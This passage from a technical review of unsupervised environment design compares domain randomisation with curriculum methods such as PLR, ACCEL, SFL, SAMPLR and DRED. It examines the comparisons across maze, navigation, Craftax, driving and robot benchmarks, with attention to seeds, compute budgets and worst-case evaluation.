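In *minimax*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2023) instead tuned each method separately, with five runs per setting. Tuning gave DR a learning rate of 0.0001 and robust PLR one of 0.0003, and their discount factors and entropy bonuses also differed. Separate tuning lets each method perform at its best, but the results then reflect these differences as well as the choice of levels. DR solved 55 per cent of the test mazes and robust PLR 82 per cent, although Coward and colleagues quote robust PLR's figure as 70. In their own experiments, which used the same PPO settings for every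 method, DR solved 69 per cent and robust PLR 66 per cent.

Coward and colleagues also changed how DR runs, so tuning may not be the only reason for this difference. PLR plays each level for a fixed number of steps, restarting it whenever an episode ends, and then moves to a new batch. In a batch of 256 steps, a student that needs 100 steps to reach the goal finishes two attempts, and the third stops after 56 steps. Repeated attempts help PLR score the level, but DR needs no score. Coward and colleagues let DR continue an unfinished episode in the next batch and draw a new level after every episode. They did not measure how much this change alone improved DR.

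### How many seeds?

Training results also depend on the student's initial weights and the levels it happens to draw, so researchers repeat each run with different random seeds. In the experiments of Coward and colleagues, solve rates typically had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points between seeds. With that much variation, two methods must differ by more than about 7 points for the difference to be statistically significant with ten seeds per method, 10 points with five seeds and 16 points with three. In the same researchers' 60-wall mazes, the average solve rates for DR, PLR, robust PLR and ACCEL were all within 6 points of one another.

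A few failed runs can make a poor method statistically indistinguishable from the best. On one robot, Gilewicz and colleagues found that the best method succeeded in 91.2 per cent of attempts. DR-easy averaged 90.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and was significantly worse. PAIRED with two-way cloning averaged only 70.3 per cent but was not significantly worse, because its standard deviation over five seeds was 26.4.

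### Updates, steps or hours?

UED methods often play levels without learning from them, so equal numbers of gradient updates do not mean equal simulation. If robust PLR replays stored levels half the time, it plays two batches for every batch it learns from. It therefore uses twice as many simulator steps as DR for the same number of updates, or makes half as many updates for the same number of steps.

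The two maze libraries equalized different measures of training. In *minimax*, Jiang and colleagues gave every method 30,000 updates, which took about three hours for DR and five for robust PLR. Coward and colleagues gave every method 245.76 million environment steps, which took 1.5 hours for DR and 1.0 for robust PLR. Robust PLR therefore had about two thirds more computing time than DR in the first comparison and a third less in the second.

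Even a budget measured in steps depends on which steps researchers count. Coward and colleagues include the steps of PAIRED's antagonist. Gilewicz and colleagues leave them out, so PAIRED simulates twice as many steps as the other methods in their benchmark. In the SHED experiments, Li and colleagues limit the number of training levels for each student. That limit excludes the computation used to train SHED's teacher beforehand, which they argue is spread over many students.

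Rutherford and colleagues' single-robot JaxNav experiments show how much steps and time can differ. Each update uses 256 parallel environments for 512 steps, so 50 updates use about 6.6 million steps. Before each set of 50 updates, SFL tests 5,000 levels for 2,000 steps each, which adds 10 million. Over the full 2,250 updates, DR takes about 295 million steps and SFL about 745 million. Limited to DR's total, SFL could have made only about 890 updates.

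| Method | Simulator steps per 50 updates | Steps run one after another | Time for a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 6.6 million | 25,600 | 42 minutes |
| SFL | 16.6 million | 27,600 | 46 minutes |
| Robust PLR | 13.1 million | 51,200 | 84 minutes |

SFL takes two and a half times as many steps as DR but only 10 per cent more time. Rutherford and colleagues explain that a graphics processor can run thousands of test levels in parallel and that testing requires no gradients. The third column, calculated from their settings, roughly fits this explanation. SFL's search adds only 2,000 sequential steps, whereas robust PLR plays its extra levels in batches of 256, which doubles the number of sequential steps. However, robust ACCEL, which they say takes three times as many steps, ran for 98 minutes rather than the predicted 125.

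These times are averages over three seeds on one type of processor, and they exclude logging and tuning. With logging, SFL took about 6 per cent longer than ACCEL, so Rutherford and colleagues gave SFL 6 per cent fewer steps. Robust PLR and robust ACCEL kept their full number of updates, so they ran for about twice as long as SFL.

The times also apply only to JaxNav with one robot. With several robots, Rutherford and colleagues matched the number of updates instead, and on the same type of processor SFL ran for 25 hours and ACCEL for 18. Part of SFL's advantage in the runs with several robots could therefore come from 38 per cent more computing time. In a slow simulator that can't run thousands of levels at once, SFL's extra steps would take far longer.

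Comparing methods after the same number of updates can also be misleading when batch sizes differ. Jiang and colleagues varied the number of parallel environments in *minimax* from 32 to 2,048. Larger batches generally reached a given solve rate with fewer updates but more steps.

### Small sets of hand-designed levels

Most UED papers test students on levels designed by people. Rutherford and colleagues object that such levels are arbitrary and don't test UED's central promise that a student can handle its worst solvable levels.

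When a test set has only a few levels, each one has a large effect on the average score. Jiang and colleagues' 2021 test set has eight kinds of maze, and some are close variants of others (Labyrinth2, for example, is Labyrinth rotated). On two mazes shaped like branching trees, DR scored 0.0, while robust PLR scored 0.6 and 0.4. Robust PLR's average return over all eight mazes was about 0.25 higher than DR's, but it would have been only about 0.17 higher without these two. Running the student 100 times on each maze measures its score there more precisely but doesn't make the set more representative.

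Jiang and colleagues chose their settings in 2021 using three of the eight test mazes, and *minimax* used the same three. A method with more settings to tune has more opportunities to fit those mazes.

Hand-designed levels are still useful because they contain structures that random generation rarely produces. Gilewicz and colleagues combine the two approaches by generating many versions of designed terrain, such as stairs, slopes and trenches. Their held-out test has 1,792 levels, 64 for each combination of seven terrain types and four strengths. On this test, ACCEL succeeded in 45 per cent of attempts with the Go1 and DR-easy in 39 per cent, whereas DR-easy did better than ACCEL on mild random terrain.

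### Measuring the worst levels

To measure CVaR, a student's average success on its own worst levels, Rutherford and colleagues do the following for each trained student:

1. Draw 10,000 random levels, all of them solvable.
2. Run the student for ten episodes on each level and record its success rate.
3. Select the α per cent of levels with the lowest success rates. For α = 1, this is 100 levels.
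4. Run the student again on the selected levels and average its success in the new episodes only.

They repeat this for every seed and report the mean and standard error. At α = 100, the measure equals average success on random levels.

The new episodes in step 4 are necessary because the selected levels include some where the student was merely unlucky. Suppose a student has a true success rate of 0.5 on all 10,000 levels. If it plays ten episodes per level, it will succeed at most once on about 107 levels. Averaging the original results on the worst 100 levels would give a CVaR of 0.09, while new episodes on those levels would give about 0.5, the correct value.

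Gilewicz and colleagues use fewer episodes but correct for the same bias. They run each policy on every level in two separate sets of four episodes. They select the worst quarter of levels using one set and measure success on the other, then swap the sets. Without this correction, a policy that succeeded half the time on every level would appear to have a CVaR of 0.19.

Neither procedure guarantees that the selected levels are the worst ones. Suppose a student's success rate is 0.5 on 100 levels and 0.95 on the other 9,900. The true CVaR at α = 1 is 0.5. After ten episodes on each level, about 16 of the 100 selected levels would be ones with a 0.95 success rate, and new episodes on the selected levels would give an average success rate of about 0.57. More episodes in step 2 would reduce this error.

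### Comparing methods level by level

Two methods can have the same average success rate whether they do equally well on every level or fail on different ones. To distinguish these cases, Rutherford and colleagues run both methods on the same random levels and average each method's success on each level over its seeds. They plot the results on a grid, where each cell counts the levels that one method solves $x$ per cent of the time and the other $y$ per cent. Levels on the diagonal are equally hard for both methods, and levels on each side of it are easier for one of them.

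Averaging over seeds hides some of the variation between students. A level with a success rate of 50 per cent may be one that every student solves half the time, or one that half the students always solve and the rest never solve.

Chance also moves levels off the diagonal, so Gilewicz and colleagues calculate how much two identical policies would appear to differ. They pool 40 episodes per level for each method. With that many episodes, the measured success rates on a level that both policies solve half the time would differ by about 9 percentage points on average. They compare the difference expected by chance with the observed one and also count the levels on which each method does better.

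### What CVaR on random levels misses

CVaR measures performance on the worst levels in a sample, while minimax regret concerns the worst level in the whole space. If a student fails on a type of level that makes up one in 100,000 random draws, a sample of 10,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of including one. Structures that require many walls in particular places are much rarer than that.

The results also depend on the random distribution, which is why SFL lost its lead on the worst Minigrid levels when the test mazes had fewer walls.

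In JaxNav and Minigrid, a level counts as solvable if a route to the goal exists. The sample can therefore include levels with irreducible regret, where unavoidable failures lower CVaR for every method. With several robots, Rutherford and colleagues check each robot's route separately, so a level can pass even if the robots block one another in a narrow corridor.

CVaR measures success, not regret. A student that wanders for 200 steps before reaching a nearby goal scores the same as one that goes straight there, although the first student has higher regret if faster routes earn more reward.

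## Does uniform domain randomisation do as well?

Domain randomisation (DR) often matches PLR and ACCEL on ordinary mazes and in Craftax. It does worse in XLand-Minigrid, and in simulated driving it needed two to four times as much training to reach the same success rate. How DR compares also depends on the code library, the test levels and the length of training, sometimes within a single environment.

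### The first comparisons

Early papers reported that UED clearly outperformed DR, first with PAIRED in mazes and then with robust PLR in mazes and CarRacing. But PAIRED did much worse than DR in CarRacing, so the early evidence favoured replaying random levels over training a generator.

Most later maze experiments use dcd, the code library released with robust PLR, as their reference. Jiang and colleagues list its results over ten runs of 30,000 updates. DR solved 62 per cent of the test mazes, PAIRED 52, robust PLR 71 and ACCEL 75. Robust PLR's lead over DR is more than four times its standard error, so chance differences between seeds probably don't explain it. But a run took 63 hours with DR, 104 with ACCEL and 119 with robust PLR. In the time robust PLR needed, DR could have made nearly twice as many updates, which might have narrowed the gap.

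### Two fast libraries that disagree

*minimax* and JaxUED both reimplemented these experiments to run about a hundred times faster, and they reached different conclusions. In *minimax*, DR solved 55 per cent of the test mazes, PAIRED 63, robust PLR 82 and ACCEL 83. In JaxUED, DR solved 69 per cent, PAIRED 61, robust PLR 66, and PLR and ACCEL 72 each. Both libraries used ten seeds per method.

Robust PLR's extra computing time does not explain its lead in *minimax*. Jiang and colleagues also built a parallel version, which plays new and replayed levels at the same time instead of in turn. It took about three hours, the same as DR, and solved 80 per cent of the mazes, although it still simulated twice as many steps.

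Robust PLR's lead over DR depended heavily on the student's memory network. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the usual recurrent network with S5, a newer kind of sequence model, DR rose to 58 per cent and robust PLR fell to 68 per cent. The lead shrank from 27 points to 10, although the levels and the selection rule were unchanged. They note that S5 students were more sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

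The fairest comparison in JaxUED is between DR and plain PLR, because both learn from every step they simulate, so equal steps mean equal updates. PLR's lead of 3 points is about one standard error. ACCEL had the same score, but Coward and colleagues allowed it more simulator steps than DR, and PAIRED twice as many, to match how earlier papers had counted steps.

Comparing DR with the best of several UED methods also favours UED. If four UED methods were exactly as good as DR, the best of them would still beat it by about 2 points on average, given ten seeds per method and the typical standard deviation of 7 points between seeds. PLR's lead of 3 points is only slightly larger.

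Robust PLR scored 27 points above DR in *minimax* but 3 points below it in JaxUED. DR's score was 14 points higher in JaxUED and robust PLR's was 16 points lower, so the stronger DR accounts for about half of the reversal. Coward and colleagues quote a lower *minimax* figure for robust PLR, 70 per cent. If that figure is correct, the stronger DR accounts for most of the reversal.

The settings may also have helped DR, because Coward and colleagues trained every method with the learning rate tuned for DR in *minimax*.

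In JaxUED, DR did best when the training mazes had at most 25 walls. It solved 54 per cent of the test mazes, compared with 47 for PLR, 46 for robust PLR and 17 for PAIRED. This reverses the 2021 result, in which robust PLR did much better than DR with 25 walls. Coward and colleagues call DR's lead significant. But with standard deviations of 9 to 12 points over ten seeds, a conventional t-test would show a significant lead only over PAIRED, not over either version of PLR.

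Later papers used their own tests and training lengths, and DR's score varied widely between them. DR solved 76 per cent of the ordinary mazes in the experiments of Mead and colleagues, 12 points behind the best of the established methods. It solved 60 per cent in those of Yuan and colleagues, 10 points behind, and 23 per cent in those of Cho and colleagues, 31 points behind. Cho and colleagues trained for only 10,000 updates. So DR usually trails at least one other method in mazes, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the experiment.

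### Several robots on one map

The established UED methods PLR and ACCEL also did not outperform DR in JaxNav with four robots. Rutherford and colleagues gave every method 22,850 updates and five runs. They tested the students on 100 random maps with four robots and on hand-designed maps with up to ten. SFL outperformed all the other methods.

Rutherford and colleagues chose the settings for PLR, ACCEL and SFL with one robot on the map and reused them with four. This may have hurt the curricula, but it applied to all three, so it does not clearly explain the difference. The way the methods combine the robots' scores does not explain it either. PLR averages the scores and SFL adds them, but every training map has four robots, so a sum and an average rank the maps in the same order.

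With one robot, DR matched the other methods in average success but fell behind SFL on the worst levels, and the same was broadly true in Minigrid. When Rutherford and colleagues limited the Minigrid test mazes to 30 walls, DR became competitive on the worst levels too, but halving the obstacles in JaxNav did not have this effect. They attribute the difference to the controls. A Minigrid student moves from tile to tile, so an open maze is easy, whereas a JaxNav robot has to control its speed and turning to get around even a few obstacles.

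### Craftax

In Craftax, established methods have struggled to beat training on random worlds. Yuan and colleagues found that only their own method, PACE, beat DR. Mitsides and colleagues used a stronger student and found that neither PLR nor SFL beat training without a curriculum.

The DiCode method beat uniform domain randomisation, but mostly by changing what the levels contain. Choosing among ordinary Craftax levels therefore seems to help much less than changing them.

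The results of Monette and colleagues are more favourable to selection, since NCC and SFL beat PLR, the best earlier curriculum. But they don't show how a well-tuned DR student with the same budget would compare in the stronger set-up of Mitsides and colleagues.

### XLand-Minigrid and other large task spaces

Among standard benchmarks, adaptive selection has its clearest advantage on XLand-Minigrid. Rutherford and colleagues drew tasks from a database of three million, each with its own goal and rules for how objects interact. Over five runs per method, SFL beat both DR and PLR in average return and on the worst tasks. An SFL run took 4 hours 51 minutes, about 3 per cent longer than a DR run, which took 4 hours 43 minutes.

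Rutherford and colleagues tuned the methods less here than in JaxNav. They kept the benchmark's default settings for PPO and tuned the curriculum methods with a single seed per setting. Monette and colleagues' method, NCC, also did well here only when it used learnability as its score, so an adaptive teacher was not enough without a suitable score.

Monette and colleagues also cite Kinetix, a collection of physics-based control tasks, as a complex environment where domain randomisation falls behind. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023), another large-scale example, adapts to unfamiliar tasks about as quickly as people do. DeepMind trained it using automated curricula and thousands of generated environments.

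### Driving through recorded traffic

In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026) compared DR with PLR in simulated driving, using up to 80,000 training scenes. Their levels are traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains about 100,000 recordings of real roads. They replay the scenes in GPUDrive, a simulator that runs hundreds at once.

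One policy controls up to 64 vehicles in each scene. Each vehicle sees its surroundings within 50 metres and must get within 2 metres of where the recorded vehicle ended up. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching this goal and a penalty of 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. Neither ends the episode, so a vehicle can crash and still count as successful.

Koprulu and colleagues compared DR with PLR using seven scores. Three are L1 value loss, PVL and MaxMC. Two are versions of learnability, one of which counts a success only if the vehicle avoids collisions and stays on the road. The other two measure how far the student's positions or actions differ from those of the recorded drivers. Four simpler curricula favoured scenes with many vehicles, few vehicles, fast traffic and widely spaced vehicles, respectively.

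Each run lasted two billion steps, which took about 60 hours on one H200 GPU. The program chose new scenes every two million steps. PLR learned from both new and replayed scenes, and its scoring added only about 1 per cent to the running time, so comparing the methods by steps is nearly the same as comparing them by time.

| Training scenes | Runs per method | Test scenes | PLR's saving in reaching 99% success |
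|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 150 | 77% less time than DR |
| 10,000 | 3 | 10,000 | over 55% fewer steps |
| 80,000 | 2 | 10,000 | 72% fewer steps |
| 1,000, on a smaller processor | 3 | 150 | 67% faster |

With 1,000 scenes, PLR reached 99 per cent success about a billion steps before DR. If time is proportional to steps, a 77 per cent time saving means that PLR needed roughly 0.3 billion steps and DR 1.3 billion. DR also reached 99 per cent, so the experiment shows a large gain in training speed and a much smaller difference, if any, in final success.

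The savings in the table come from the better scores at each scale, which were MaxMC and the difference from recorded actions with 10,000 scenes, and learnability with 80,000. Koprulu and colleagues also chose PLR's settings partly by how quickly the students succeeded on the test scenes, an advantage DR did not have. These choices probably inflate the savings but are unlikely to account for all of them. With 1,000 scenes, PLR with MaxMC stayed ahead of DR at every checkpoint even when Koprulu and colleagues halved or doubled the interval between choices of scenes, or shrank the buffer to 100 scenes.

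The test was also easy, because a vehicle had little time to crash or leave the road. Waymo withholds most of each test recording, so the goals lie only about one second of driving ahead, while training episodes last nine seconds.

DR students drove more like people than PLR students did. Koprulu and colleagues scored the final policies with the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a set of measures that compare simulated driving with recorded driving. DR scored 0.689 for overall realism, while PLR scored between 0.628 with learnability and 0.657 with MaxMC. The gap widened when the student drove one vehicle among recorded traffic, where DR scored 0.669 and PLR with learnability scored 0.556. However, PLR students stayed somewhat closer to the recorded paths on average. Koprulu and colleagues conclude that selecting scenes cannot make up for a reward that ignores realism.

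### What the driving curriculum favoured

PLR's selection was much gentler here than in the maze experiments. The score-based part of the replay probability is proportional to

$$\text{rank}^{-1/\beta},$$

where a higher temperature $\beta$ spreads replays more evenly. With 1,000 scenes and $\beta = 1$, the top tenth would receive 69 per cent of these replays. Koprulu and colleagues used values of 2 and 4, which give the top tenth 30 and 18 per cent. Uniform sampling would give it 10 per cent. The buffer also held the entire training set, so PLR never discarded a scene. A mild departure from uniform sampling was apparently enough to save most of the training time.

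With sharper selection, from a buffer of only 100 scenes, students reached high success early but collided and left the road more often for the first 600 updates.

It is less clear that the scores found the right scenes. Learnability here uses the share of vehicles that reach their goals in an episode, whereas SFL measures how often each robot succeeds over repeated attempts. If five vehicles in a scene always succeed and five always fail, the outcome never varies, so SFL's sum would be zero, but the driving score is 0.25, the maximum.

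The driving version of learnability also favours scenes with few vehicles. One failure among two vehicles gives a score of 0.25, and one failure among twenty gives less than 0.05. In the 1,000-scene experiment, selection by this score drifted towards scenes with few vehicles, while selection by the regret estimates drifted towards crowded ones. With 80,000 scenes, however, a fixed preference for crowded scenes was the only simple curriculum that matched PLR with learnability. Agents therefore learned about equally fast under two curricula with apparently opposite preferences, though each curriculum had only two runs.

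### Useful levels may turn up by chance

DR can waste levels and still train the student well if random sampling supplies enough useful ones. In single-robot JaxNav, random levels had a mean learnability of 0.01. That would be the mean if the student solved 4 per cent of levels half the time and the rest always or never. A batch of 256 levels would then contain about ten partly solved ones, and a full run of 2,250 updates about 23,000. A curriculum could make better use of the other 246 places in each batch, but the DR student already gets steady practice. This fits the small differences in average success in single-robot JaxNav.

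It also fits a result from Craftax, where Monette and colleagues found that NCC did better with a fixed set of random worlds than when it kept searching for higher-scoring ones. They suggest that the search may be unnecessary where good levels are common.

If this explanation is right, a student trained with DR should learn more slowly but catch up with enough training. That happened in the driving experiment and in the 2021 mazes with up to 50 walls. DR has more trouble when random generation rarely produces what the test requires, as in the mazes where the student must fetch a key.

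The amount of compute wasted on useless levels depends on the simulator. *Syllabus* (2024), a library for adding curricula to existing training code, supports NetHack, a dungeon game that can take people more than 50,000 steps to win. NetHack runs so fast that updating the policy and choosing actions take longer than simulating the game. A teacher that tests levels before training would avoid updating the policy on useless ones, but it would still have to run the policy on every level it tests.

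### The test may match the training levels

Domain randomisation (DR) maximises average return on the random level distribution, so a curriculum that favours other levels starts at a disadvantage when the test uses that same distribution. Monette and colleagues point out that this is the case in Craftax, where Yuan and colleagues found that PLR and ACCEL both did worse than DR.

Gilewicz and colleagues found the same pattern with four-legged robots. Random sampling of easy levels beat ACCEL on mild random terrain, but ACCEL did better on designed terrain such as stairs and trenches.

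DR can lose even when the test matches the training distribution. SFL beat it on random four-robot JaxNav maps from that distribution, and in XLand-Minigrid on tasks from the benchmark used for training. Selecting better levels can raise average performance on random ones by teaching skills faster than random practice does. DR is hard to beat on matching tests mainly for curricula whose chosen levels teach little.

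### The scores may be poor

The four-robot JaxNav result supports this explanation best. SFL draws on the same random maps as DR and PLR, so useful maps must have been available, and PLR didn't make good use of them. However, SFL also runs each map for 2,000 steps before scoring it, compared with 512 for PLR, so the scoring method may not fully explain the difference.

The key mazes isolate the effect of the score more cleanly. When Mead and colleagues changed only robust PLR's score, from PVL to their own MNA, robust PLR went from 49 points behind DR to 32 points ahead.

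*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) gives some further support from a cooperative game. It adapts DR and robust PLR to Overcooked, in which two players prepare and serve food. It uses 6,000 generated kitchens, and a path search checks that the players can reach every object they need. Over three seeds, students trained with a return-based score did better than those trained with a regret estimate.

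The driving results fit less well. MaxMC worked at every scale Koprulu and colleagues tried, despite its poor record in JaxNav. Scoring scenes by their differences from recorded driving also sped up training, although these differences correlated little with success or collisions over training as a whole. Koprulu and colleagues suggest that early in training the differences indicate which scenes are difficult. When prioritisation is gentle and no scenes are discarded, errors in a rough score may do little harm.

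The L1 value loss was the weakest score with 1,000 scenes, and its return was only slightly higher than DR's. Because it takes absolute values, it gives high priority to scenes with collisions, which carry large penalties and do not end the episode.

### The benchmark may be saturated

If DR already solves 95 per cent of a test, no curriculum can beat it by more than 5 points. Monette and colleagues left single-robot JaxNav out of their experiments because its results were already highly saturated. Their learning curves overlapped in Minigrid, and their largest gain was in XLand-Minigrid, which they describe as less saturated. In a saturated test, methods can still differ in how quickly they learn or how well they do on the worst levels, which is where SFL's advantage appeared in JaxNav.

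Saturation cannot explain DR's strength in Craftax. DiCode's students scored 17 per cent higher than students trained without a curriculum, so PLR and SFL had plenty of room to improve on training without one. It also does not explain DR's lead in JaxUED's 25-wall mazes, where DR solved barely half of the tests.

### The comparisons side by side

Where several methods beat domain randomisation (DR), the table lists the best one, which may be a new method tested by the people who proposed it. Margins in points are percentage points of success unless marked otherwise.

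| Environment | Experiment | Leading method | Margin | What was matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing | Jiang and colleagues (2021) | Robust PLR | 193 reward points over DR | Simulator steps |
| Mazes, dcd | Jiang and colleagues | ACCEL | 13 points over DR | Updates |
| Mazes, *minimax* | Jiang and colleagues | ACCEL | 28 points over DR | Updates |
| Mazes, JaxUED, 60 walls | Coward and colleagues | PLR, tied with ACCEL | 3 points over DR | Simulator steps for PLR; ACCEL had more |
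| Mazes, JaxUED, 25 walls | Coward and colleagues | DR | 7 points over PLR | Simulator steps |
| Mazes | Cho and colleagues | TRACED | 43 points over DR | Updates |
| Mazes | Yuan and colleagues | PACE | 23 points over DR | Updates |
| Mazes with keys, 13×13 | Mead and colleagues | DEGen | 41 points over DR | Not computing time |
| Minigrid, up to 60 walls | Rutherford and colleagues | SFL on the worst levels | Little difference on hand-drawn mazes | Updates, and nearly time |
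| JaxNav, one robot | Rutherford and colleagues | SFL on the worst levels | Little difference on average | Approximately time |
| JaxNav, four robots | Rutherford and colleagues | SFL | PLR and ACCEL no better than DR | Updates |
| XLand-Minigrid | Rutherford and colleagues | SFL | Ahead on average and on the worst tasks | Approximately time |
| Craftax | Yuan and colleagues | PACE | 3.5 reward points over DR | Simulator steps |
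| Craftax, stronger student | Mitsides and colleagues | DiCode | 17% more return than no curriculum | Simulator steps |
| Four-legged robot, mild terrain | Gilewicz and colleagues | DR on easy levels | 8 points over ACCEL | Simulator steps |
| Four-legged robot, designed terrain | Gilewicz and colleagues | ACCEL | 6 points over DR on easy levels | Simulator steps |
| Driving, 1,000 to 80,000 scenes | Koprulu and colleagues | PLR | 55 to 77% less training to reach 99% success | Simulator steps, and nearly time |

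## Does protecting the worst case cost average performance?

Domain randomisation (DR) maximises average return over random levels, while minimax regret minimises the largest shortfall from the best possible return on any level. If a single policy can do as well as possible on every level, it achieves both aims. The aims conflict when doing better on some levels means doing worse on others. How much average return is lost by protecting the worst case then depends on how common each kind of level is.

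### Two policies

Suppose policy A has zero regret everywhere except on one rare kind of level, where its regret is 1. Policy B has a regret of 0.2 on every level. The minimax regret rule selects B, because its largest regret is 0.2 and A's is 1.

If the rare kind makes up a share $q$ of levels, A's average regret is $q$ and B's is 0.2. Lower average regret means higher average return, so A does better on average when the rare kind makes up less than 20 per cent of levels, even though B does better in the worst case.

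| Share of rare levels | Average regret of A | Average regret of B | Average return lost by choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.30 |

An engineer who knows that $q$ is 1 per cent and cares only about the average should choose A. Minimax regret does not use $q$, which suits the problem Savage had in mind, where nobody can assign the probabilities.

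A policy's average regret can't exceed its largest regret, so B never averages more than 0.2 below the best policy, whatever the mix of levels. The smaller the lowest achievable maximum regret, the less average performance a minimax regret policy can lose.

Some of the loss in average performance may also be avoidable. Beukman and colleagues point out that policies with the same maximum regret can perform very differently on the levels a student commonly encounters.

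### Wrong beliefs about hidden facts

A curriculum can also lower average return by changing how often the student encounters conditions it can't observe. In 2022, Jiang and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car on roads that occasionally have black ice. If the teacher keeps choosing icy roads because they are difficult, the car may learn that ice is common and drive slowly in fair weather.

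The student's best action after a history $\tau$ of observations and actions depends on how probable each level is given that history:

$$P(\theta \mid \tau) \propto P(\theta)\,P(\tau \mid \theta).$$

The curriculum changes $P(\theta)$, the probability of each level before the episode starts. This can do harm when the student remains uncertain about the level, a problem Jiang and colleagues call *curriculum-induced covariate shift*. If the history $\tau$ identifies the level, the change does no harm, because $P(\theta \mid \tau)$ is then 1 for that level under any curriculum that includes it.

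They tested it in a game where the student kicks open locked doors to pass through up to eight rooms, then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct in each level, and the student can't tell which. A correct apple earns 3, a correct banana earns 10, and a wrong choice earns nothing. The apple is correct in 70 per cent of levels, so always eating the apple earns 2.1 on average and always eating the banana earns 3.0. The apple is the better choice only if it is correct in more than about 77 per cent of levels. A curriculum that raised the share of apple levels from 70 to 80 per cent would therefore teach the student to eat the apple, and its average return in deployment would be 30 per cent lower.

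A regret teacher has an incentive to do this. If the student always eats the banana, its regret is 3 on apple levels and zero on banana levels, so the teacher chooses apple levels. If the student switches to apples, its regret on banana levels is 10, so the teacher switches to those. At equilibrium, the student eats the banana with probability 10/13, and its regret is 2.3 on both kinds of level. Lowering the largest regret from 3 to 2.3 reduces the average return to 2.79, which is 0.21, or 7 per cent, below the best average.

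In training, the game didn't settle, and the share of apple levels in robust PLR's curriculum swung widely. After 200 million steps, its students had the lowest returns of any method. DR kept the right proportions but rarely taught students to get through the rooms, and its average return levelled off at about 1.0. The best results came from what Jiang and colleagues call naive grounding, where the teacher chooses the rooms but the correct fruit is drawn at random with its true probability. These students learned to eat the banana and solved levels with more rooms. The advantage over robust PLR shrank when the apple's true probability was further from 10/13, because a larger shift is then needed to change the best choice.

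### Correcting beliefs with SAMPLR

Naive grounding prevents the teacher from choosing the hidden facts at all. That does little harm in the fruit game, where the hidden fact only affects the final reward. On an icy road, however, the student may need extra practice on ice that it would rarely meet by chance. Jiang and colleagues' method, Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR), lets the teacher choose icy roads but corrects what the student learns from them. In their driving experiments, it works as follows:

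1. Robust PLR chooses a track with high estimated regret, and the student drives on it.
2. At each time step, a second simulator copies the car's exact position and motion. It then redraws the ice on the track ahead, using the true distribution and what has happened on the drive so far.
3. The second simulator carries out the student's action, and the student learns from the resulting reward and next state.
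4. The original drive continues on the track that the teacher chose.

The student therefore practises in the situations the teacher selects, but learns from consequences that occur as often as they would in deployment.

The true ice rate varies from track to track, with an average of 6 per cent of tiles. It follows a Beta(1, 15) distribution, so after $N_+$ icy tiles and $N_-$ dry ones, the expected rate ahead is

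$$\frac{1+N_+}{16+N_+ +N_-}.$$

After 20 dry tiles, the expected rate of icy tiles is 3 per cent. If half of the 20 are icy, it is 31 per cent. So the student can learn to be careful on an icy track without becoming too cautious on a dry one.

The table shows average returns on the Formula One tracks, over ten runs of five million steps per method.

| Ice on the test tracks | DR | Robust PLR | Robust PLR with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
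|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% of tiles | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% of tiles | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% of tiles | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

Robust PLR scored lowest at every ice rate. Its students saw less ice than students trained with DR, so too much ice doesn't explain the low scores. Jiang and colleagues suggest that dry tracks allow higher returns and so leave more room for regret. The teacher's selection therefore made students worse both on average and in rare conditions.

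SAMPLR matched naive grounding on the true distribution and did much better on very icy tracks, where its lead was statistically significant at ice rates of 40 per cent and above. In this experiment, protecting against rare conditions did not measurably reduce average performance. SAMPLR also made only half as many gradient updates as DR.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The designer must know the true distribution of the hidden facts, and the simulator must be able to return to any state. Jiang and colleagues also used an exact copy of the simulator and exact probabilities for the ice ahead, whereas a learned model would introduce errors.

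### Drift away from the target task

The designer often has only a sample of levels from the task that matters. Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) argue in *DRED* that most UED experiments hide this problem by treating every solvable level as part of the task. In practice, the useful levels may be a small, structured part of what a simulator can produce.

A Minigrid task illustrates the effect. Green moss tiles are more common near the goal, and orange lava tiles are less common there. The student sees only its immediate surroundings, so it does best by heading towards moss and away from lava. A teacher free to place tiles anywhere will also produce mazes where moss is unrelated to the goal's location, or even leads away from it. Training on these mazes teaches the student to ignore or misread the clue.

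To measure this drift, Garcin and colleagues define the *shift-induced gap*,

$$\text{ShiftGap}(\pi) = \sum_i P(i)\,V_i(\pi) - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{i\in L} V_i(\pi),$$

where $P(i)$ is the probability that the curriculum chooses level $i$, $V_i$ is the student's return there, and $L$ is the set of sample levels. A student that averages 0.9 on the curriculum's levels and 0.6 on the sample levels has a gap of 0.3.

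Data-regularised environment design (DRED) starts with 512 sample levels. Before training the student, it fits a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each level into a short code and learns to rebuild the level from it. DRED creates new levels by blending the codes of two sample levels and decoding the result. The student plays each new level without learning from it. DRED stores the level if the student solves it at least once and its L1 value loss is higher than that of the lowest-scoring generated level in the buffer.

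DRED also controls how often the student trains on generated levels. The replay distribution is

$$P = (1-\rho)\big[(1-\eta)P_{\text{sample}} + \eta P_{\text{all}}\big] + \rho P_{\text{old}},$$

where $P_{\text{sample}}$ favours high-scoring sample levels, $P_{\text{all}}$ favours high-scoring levels from the whole buffer, and $P_{\text{old}}$ favours sample levels that have gone longest without a replay. The weight $\eta$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training, because levels outside the target task do the most damage early on.

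DRED outperformed the baselines on both ordinary and extreme levels of the target task. After 27,000 updates, with five runs per method, its average return on 2,048 unseen levels from the task was 1.2 times that of the best baseline. On 448 unusual levels that still followed the moss and lava rules, its solve rate was twice that of DR, the next best method. On levels with nine times the area, it solved three times as many as the best baseline.

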